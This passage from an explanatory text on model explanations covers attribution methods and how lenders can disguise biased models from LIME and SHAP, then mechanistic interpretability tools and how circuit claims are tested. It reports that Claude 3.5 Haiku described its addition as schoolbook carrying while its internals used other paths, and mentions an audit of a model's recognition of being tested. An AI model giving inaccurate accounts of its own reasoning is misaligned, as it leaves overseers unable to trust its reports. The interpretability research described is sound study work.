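Since nobody has negative income or debt payments, this network gives every applicant the same score as the original. For the refused applicant, the units have values 4, 1.5, 0 and 0.5, and the score is again 0.5. The Shapley values also match for any reference. Yet no unit in the rebuilt network holds the income left after subtracting twice the debts, which was the original's main quantity. Unit $c$ instead becomes active only when twice the debts exceed the income.

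Someone with white-box access can tell the two networks apart. For the applicant who earns 2,500 and pays 1,500, switching off the original network's first unit changes nothing, because that unit is already at zero. Switching off $c$ in the rebuilt network lowers the score from −1.5 to −2.5. Activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another, relies on interventions of this kind.

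This limit doesn't affect the applicant, since both networks would reach the same decision about any given person. Sundararajan and colleagues consider invariance a virtue because training can produce different weights for the same function, and the blame assigned to income shouldn't depend on which weights it produced. The limit does matter to a developer who plans to edit the network, or to anyone who claims that the network computes some particular quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, doesn't address "the logic employed by the network".

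The argument doesn't cover every attribution method. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the layers, and Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two equivalent networks for which these methods give different attributions.

Attribution also can't distinguish two networks that differ only on inputs the explainer never evaluates. Suppose a lender's network subtracts an extra $10\max(0,\, x_2 - 2)$ from the original score, a steep penalty on debt payments above 2,000 euros. The Shapley calculation against the reference applicant, who earns 5,000 and pays 1,000, uses four inputs, which are the two applicants' own figures and the two ways of mixing them. None has debt payments above 1,500 euros, so the attributions don't change. But for a household that earns 10,000 and pays 2,500, the penalty lowers the score from 5.5 to 0.5, and the lender refuses the loan.

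Adding more features doesn't solve this problem. With twenty features, the exact calculation against one reference uses about a million inputs, but they all combine feature values from the same two people. If two networks match only on the tested inputs, the difference between them may first appear in a decision about a real person.

### Disguised models

A dishonest lender can exploit the gap with a model that discriminates against real people but not against the explainer's artificial ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such models using data about criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. Each model decided purely by race or gender when the input looked real, but switched to a harmless rule when it looked like one of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP produce.

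On the German loan data, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in 91% of test cases, although gender alone decided them. The attack worked somewhat less well against SHAP. It removed gender from first place in 85% of cases, and the disguised model made the same decision as the openly biased one for only 80% of applicants. On the data about defendants, the attack on SHAP succeeded in 84% of cases with one harmless feature, but in 67% with two.

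Building a model like this takes deliberate effort, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary lenders' attributions hide discrimination. But it does mean that an inspector can't clear a lender just because gender is absent from the SHAP scores. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a countermeasure.

### Sanity checks

An explanation can also look convincing but have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

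Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the weights were randomised, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed. The maps that barely changed resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, even though the signed correlation with the original map had dropped to about zero. Guided Backpropagation uses the network's internal activations, so its result shows that access to the internals doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful.

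*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity check depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The check is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It can disqualify a method for a given model, but a map that passes because it changes with the weights may still be wrong.

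### Conflicting attributions

When two feature attribution methods disagree about the same decision, practitioners usually have no principled way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One described a loan denial for which two explanations disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

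Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, with 20 features, than on the data about defendants, with 7. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

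*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows how much choice this leaves the lender. With a common type of model trained on the German loan data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. The explanation also depends on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP values for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

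Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision. This seems right for numerical scores, as the two reference applicants above illustrate. But some explanations are still better than others. In Slack and colleagues' loan model, gender alone decided real cases, so an explanation that omits gender is false.

These experiments are several years old, but more recent work on credit data has found similar, milder problems. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept stable ranks, while the ranks of the others varied a lot. A lender can therefore be fairly confident about a dominant reason, but less confident about the third or fourth on its list.

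In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Covering 80% of the total attribution took eight of the seventeen features, so a letter with three reasons would leave out a good deal. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations change when a lender records ages in bands instead of exact years. When the researchers reran the software, LIME's scores for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, which may have hidden any effect of the bands.

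Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement as something developers can train into a model, and two methods that agree can both miss the same thing.

### Contestation and recourse

The usual reply is that applicants need to be able to challenge a decision (contestation) or get a better one next time (recourse), not to know the mechanism. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) similarly fits the explanation to its audience. The driver of a partly automated car needs to know only that the car hasn't recognised a cyclist, while engineers investigating a crash need to know much more.

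The reply works for recourse if the explanation is a counterfactual and the lender has run it through the model. "You would have been approved with debt payments of 1,400 euros" is true of both the toy network and the rebuilt one. The applicant can rely on it if they can make the change, their other figures stay the same, and the lender still uses the same model when they reapply. Bordt and colleagues found that, for a typical person in the German loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

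Attribution scores are much less useful for this. The applicant in the earlier example had a default risk of 0.80. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.55 and fills in unknown features with a typical person's values, a typical income would lower this applicant's risk to 0.50, and the lender would approve the loan. A different model might predict 0.40 from income only and 0.60 from late payments only, with the other two predictions unchanged. The Shapley values would still be 0.20 for income and 0.40 for late payments, so the applicant would get the same letter. But a typical income would lower their risk only to 0.60, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

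Feature attributions can help people contest a decision when the fault is in the data. An applicant who learns that late payments counted against them can check their credit file and find that the payments belong to somebody else. This works even if the feature's exact score is debatable, as long as the feature influenced the decision. Attributions also help when the person explaining and the person reading want the same thing. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions in a chemistry network, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

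A refused applicant and a lender often want different things from an explanation. The lender chooses the method, the settings and the reference group, and if the applicant suspects discrimination, the lender has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for complaint. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) discusses the view that transparency should be judged by how far it enables people to contest decisions. It also relays a warning that a right to explanation could permit poor decisions as long as everyone receives some explanation, usable or not.

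Bordt and colleagues advise that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example with paired applications. This is sound advice for detecting discrimination, but it doesn't help an applicant who has only the letter. A regulator could stop the lender from picking a convenient explanation for each person by setting the method and the reference group before any decisions are made, but that wouldn't make the chosen group the right one.

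## How mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internals

The toy scorer and its rebuilt version produce identical scores for any given applicant, and only switching off single units distinguished them. Mechanistic interpretability uses such interventions on networks whose algorithms nobody wrote down. Barez and colleagues set two criteria for it. An analysis must examine a model's internals, such as its units, weights or attention layers, and it must support causal claims by changing something inside the model and observing the result. SHAP meets neither criterion.

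### How much researchers try to explain

Full reverse engineering means recovering a network's whole algorithm. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) came close to this for a very small, one-layer transformer that adds whole numbers. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, combine attention layers with MLP layers, which are like the layers of the toy network. Quirke and Barez found that the addition model handles the digit positions in parallel and uses different algorithms for different positions.

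They also explained why the model went wrong on one rare kind of sum. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four more digits. A carry runs that far in about one in 22,000 random five-digit sums, so a test of a thousand sums would probably not include one.

Most research on large models aims for less. A circuit explains one behaviour, usually on a limited set of inputs. Other work only builds tools that detect one property in the activations or strengthen or weaken it. For example, adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the activations might make a model more polite without revealing how it produces polite text. Barez and colleagues warn that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism behind it. A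 developer who reports using mechanistic interpretability may have explained a whole algorithm, one behaviour, or nothing about how the model works.

### Internal features and superposition

Each unit in the toy scorer has a plain meaning, but the units in a large network's MLP layers, called neurons, often seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

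Researchers therefore look for internal features, which can be patterns across many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The list of activations $h$ is then roughly a weighted sum

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as approximately true in many experiments. It isn't the whole story. A study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread of how a model decides where to break a line of text found that the number of characters in the line lies along a strongly curved path, not along one straight direction.

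A model may also represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{DNA}} = (1,\,0), \qquad d_{\text{legal}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_{\text{Hebrew}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

To read off a concept, multiply each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and add the results.

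| Concepts in the text | Activations | Reading for DNA | Reading for legal | Reading for Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DNA and legal | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer discards negative readings, it reads a single concept without interference and two concepts at half strength each. When all three occur together, the information is lost. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of these three. But the first neuron is confusing on its own, since a value of −0.5 could mean either legal language or Hebrew.

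### Probes

A probe is the simplest way to look for a known concept. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether the file-deleting agent's activations carry the information that a folder is still in use. They collect examples of folders in use and folders not in use, record the activations $h$ for each, and fit a formula such as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the folder is in use, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. They then check the probe on examples it was not trained on.

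If the probe does well, the information is in the activations, but the agent's choice to delete may not depend on it. For example, if the toy scorer had a third unit, $h_3 = \max(0, x_1 - 3)$, with a weight of zero in the score, a probe on this unit would detect perfectly whether an applicant earns more than 3,000 euros. Yet changing the unit's value would never change a score. Barez and colleagues count a probe as part of a mechanistic analysis only when researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model.

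### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an internal value matters by copying it from one run of the model into another. It starts with two similar prompts that lead to different answers. The "clean" prompt might be "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the "corrupted" prompt might replace Dallas with Oakland, a city in California.

The researcher also needs a score for the answer. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the numbers that a model assigns to possible next tokens and then converts into probabilities. Here, the score is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one.

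The researcher saves the output of one attention head, which is one of several parts of an attention layer that work side by side. They run the corrupted prompt again, replace that head's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the calculation continue. The score is now 2.0. Lan and colleagues define the effect of patching a component $k$ as the change in the score $F$:

$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{patched run}) - F(\text{corrupted run}) = 2.0 - (-1.0) = 3.0.$$

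The whole gap between the two prompts is $3.0 - (-1.0) = 4.0$, so patching this head restores $3.0/4.0 = 75\%$ of the effect.

The model now ranks Austin higher even though the prompt mentions Oakland. So the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Later layers use that information, which a probe couldn't have shown.

The result doesn't show what the head computes. An earlier layer may have worked out "Texas", and the head may only move it to the end of the sentence. The result also doesn't show that the model needs the head, since other parts may take over when it is missing. Lan and colleagues add that before calling a set of components a circuit, one should also check that removing any of them makes the set a worse match for the model's behaviour.

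The percentages restored by patching different parts of the network also need not add up to 100%, so the other 25% is not necessarily due to the rest of the network. If two heads carry the same information and a later layer needs it only once, patching either head could restore 100%.

The percentage also depends on the score. If the researcher had used the probability of Austin in a choice between only the two cities, the three values would have been 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the same patch would have restored about 90% of the effect. Lan and colleagues warn that such a change can even reverse which components look most important.

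### Sparse autoencoders

Patching and probing require a researcher to choose in advance which component or concept to test. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can look for internal features without choosing them beforehand. The autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features at a time. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the autoencoder as a two-layer network with a penalty that favours sparsity in the hidden layer.

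In a basic version, the first layer turns the activations $h$ into feature strengths $f$, and the second turns these back into an estimate $\hat h$:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the two tables of weights, $W_e$ and $W_d$, and the constants, $b_e$ and $b_d$, to minimise the loss

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

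The example with two neurons and three concepts shows what the penalty does. A DNA sequence produces the activations (1, 0). The strengths (1, 0, 0) for DNA, legal language and Hebrew rebuild these activations exactly. The strengths (2, 1, 1) also rebuild them exactly, since the three directions add up to zero, but they would wrongly indicate that all three concepts are present. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. Lowering the strength for DNA from 1 to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.0975, so the penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate.

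Researchers then label a feature by looking at passages in which it is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA, legal language and Hebrew text. Later autoencoders produced millions of features from large language models. A sensible label doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, so researchers also need to test this by intervening on the feature.

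### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the step from one layer to the next. To describe that step, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, also using sparsely active features. In the loss above, the layer's true output replaces $h$ in the error term.

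In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a version of the transcoder whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. They applied it, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that does roughly the same calculation in more readable parts. For each prompt, they took the attention patterns directly from the original model and added error terms to cover the remaining difference. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but their size gives some idea of how much of the calculation the features miss.

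The researchers used the replacement model to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Each node is an active internal feature, and each link shows how much one feature contributed to another. The researchers then removed the weak nodes and links, manually grouped features with similar meanings, and formed a hypothesis about the steps the network took.

For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step path. The researchers then tested the hypothesis in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

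Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They write that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. When the model looked for the opposite of "small" in one of their examples, a crucial step seemed to be this selection of which words to attend to.

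### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The addition circuit is one of the clearest findings from this method. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached 95. To find out what each feature responded to, they also recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Researchers found that the network adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers that end in 6 and 9 activate an entry in what amounts to a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

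The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The researchers computed the graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The graph is partial, so the model may also have done some carrying, but the graph contains two working paths that the reply doesn't mention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

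Testing the model from outside might not have revealed the difference. If the rough path had produced 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so even a mistake could have seemed to confirm the model's account.

The entry for 6 and 9 in the addition table is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year, 1995. The model seems to compute the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as this hypothesis implies. How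 the model recognises that a citation requires addition remains unexplained.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum. For example, on a dial with the digits 0 to 9, starting at 6 and moving 9 places forward ends at 5, so turning the dial gives the same last digit as the addition table. The two accounts may describe different algorithms, or partly similar ones studied with different tools.

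### The pragmatic and the ambitious programme

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They suggest measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests whose results would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Their leading example is an Anthropic audit in which researchers weakened a model's internal recognition that it was being tested.

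The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Both measures improved, but nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it found that its prediction that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. Autoencoders also gave poor results for making models forget things, but they were useful for discovering things that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

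Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed, and don't want everyone to abandon it. Some critics think they still concede too much. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that requiring research to prove useful within ten years would exclude such work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the more practical problem that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that use only outputs, so if both compete on the same task, the projects that survive are those that perform best on it, whether or not they produced any understanding.

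Which programme is right depends partly on the claim someone needs to support. A monitor that reliably catches the file-deleting agent's dangerous deletions is useful even if nobody knows exactly what it detects. But Barez and colleagues hold that mechanistic analysis is necessary to show that a model lacks a capability, or to give guarantees for inputs outside the test set. An analysis that covers a small fraction of the mechanisms can't do this by itself, because the capability may be in the rest. Claims of this kind therefore seem to require the ambitious programme, or at least a complete account of the relevant part of a model.

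In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations. A third, developmental interpretability, studies how models learn, and a fourth traces the causes of a model's behaviours over time. In introspective interpretability, models explain their own internals. The addition example is a good reason to check such explanations against the internals. Automated interpretability uses software, including AI agents, for parts of the research. Barez and colleagues also note that much of the field assumes mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

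### Whether single neurons are readable

In 2026, several groups challenged the view that single neurons are unreadable, which had made autoencoders and transcoders popular. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a method that traces circuits directly through neurons.

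In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. In an early image model, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now holds that no later neuron reads the combination. Changing the model's architecture, but not its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

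Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, which can take both signs in such models. These estimates are far more optimistic than the 2023 results in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric.

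Part of the difference comes from what counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as the ordinary expansion of one job to related text, but a stricter reader could count several jobs. The essay calls its argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

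In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. In a fairly easy test, another model used these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and filled in its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

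Anthropic published related results in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is consistent even though its activity looks polysemantic. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still play different roles at different times.

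Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the neurons' contributions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It uses slopes that describe how small changes in one layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and they built an improved version. Counts that depend on the lens may therefore change somewhat as the tool improves.

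In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

The critics question how far these results extend. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field began partly because models behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text very well and still miss a role that appears only in rare cases, much as a test on random sums can miss long carries.

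Readable neurons may also be too numerous to give a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak neurons on 23 open models, again allowing the prediction error to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest version has many more neurons, the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a correct description of each one, a person would still have to work out which mattered for a particular answer and how they worked together.

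## How mechanistic claims are tested and how they fail

Suppose a researcher reports a circuit that makes the file-deleting agent spare folders still in use. An auditor who wants to rely on this finding needs to know which tests the circuit has passed and whether a wrong circuit could also have passed them.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Researchers often judge circuits by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the whole model on the task when someone switches off everything outside it. This is a practical stand-in for faithfulness in the fuller sense, which requires the circuit to be what caused the output. A circuit is complete if it accounts for the whole behaviour, so that nothing outside it could produce the behaviour as well. It is minimal if it has no spare parts. Lan and colleagues write this condition in terms of $F_D(M, C)$, the mismatch between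 a model $M$ and a circuit $C$ on a dataset $D$:

$$F_D(M,\, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M,\, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C.$$

Sometimes no circuit meets all three criteria. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs 1 for texts about Texas and 0 for other texts. It has two units, $u$ and $v$, which both equal 1 when the text is about Texas, and its output is $\min(1, u+v)$. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is active, and necessity as the share lost when the circuit is removed.

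| Proposed circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ alone | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $v$ alone | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $u$ and $v$ | 1 | 1 | No |

Two researchers could each publish a faithful and minimal circuit, one with $u$ and the other with $v$, and disagree about where the network recognises Texas. A circuit with both units is complete but not minimal, because removing either one changes nothing. Large networks can also have such backups, which Lan and colleagues list among the known pitfalls.

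An explanation is non-identifiable when the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Lan and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) for the argument that mechanistic explanations may be fundamentally non-identifiable, since different circuits or descriptions can match the same behaviour.

The trouble with descriptions is easiest to see in causal abstraction, a formal way to compare a network with a simpler algorithm. The analyst maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then changes one of those variables and makes the corresponding change in the network. The algorithm passes if the two results always match.

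Suppose an analyst wrongly claims that the rebuilt four-unit loan scorer computes the ratio of debt to income. Nothing in the scorer divides, but two of its units hold the income and the debt payments, so the analyst can define a translation that reads off the income and calculates the ratio. To change the ratio, the analyst sets all four units to the values that an applicant with that income and the new ratio would produce. The network's score then matches the analyst's algorithm every time, but only because the translation did the division.

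Sutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. Limiting how complicated the translation can be would rule out the ratio claim, but someone still has to choose and defend that limit. Lan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to examine such assumptions along with the test results.

### Five dimensions

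In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
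| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when someone removes them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's outputs |

Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If removing the agent's supposed "in use" circuit lowers its score for sparing folders by 4 points and its scores on four unrelated tasks by 4 points each, the specificity is $4/20 = 0.2$. The agent then probably needs the circuit for most of its work. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to remove a random set of components of the same size for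 comparison, because damage to any part of a network may hurt the behaviour somewhat.

They want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including failures, not just the good results. They concede that other measures could also be reasonable, that the passing thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. The measures can also give odd results. For instance, the share of an effect that patching restores can be above 1 or below 0.

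Researchers can also test a method on networks with built-in circuits. Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes benchmarks of this type as the clearest established source of correct answers. Failure on them is strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds may still miss circuits that arise in ordinary training.

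### Two explanations of the same networks

Even careful tests can support incompatible accounts. The best example involves networks far smaller than a language model that learn to combine shuffles. Given two ways of rearranging five cards, the network must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible inputs. The rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and combining two of them is the group operation.

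Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use matrices to combine shuffles. Each shuffle can be assigned a matrix, which is a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them and picks the shuffle whose matrix best fits the product.

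The evidence for a proposed explanation of one network looked good. Two families of tables accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test error by 70%. Removing the components that the explanation relies on destroyed performance, while removing those classed as noise did not hurt it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts shuffles into classes known as cosets, such as "all shuffles that move card 1 to position 5". Such a neuron can work as follows. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position $p$ and contributes $6 - 2p$. The second shuffle takes whatever card is in some position $q$ and moves it to position 5, and it contributes $2q - 6$.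 The sum is

$$(6 - 2p) + (2q - 6) = 2(q - p),$$

which is zero exactly when $p = q$, and in that case the combined shuffle moves card 1 to position 5. If the neuron is active, the combined shuffle certainly doesn't do that. With a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of card and position, the network can identify any shuffle by elimination.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. In 126 of them, deleting every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution, which stops the two contributions from cancelling, reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. They also replaced the function $\max(0, x)$ in the neurons with the absolute value $|x|$, so that negative sums would no longer become zero. The coset account implies this should make the neurons better detectors, and the networks' error did fall.

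"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argues that most of the evidence that the networks use matrices fits equally well with their using cosets. Apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number, the paper reports no sign that the networks multiply matrices.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

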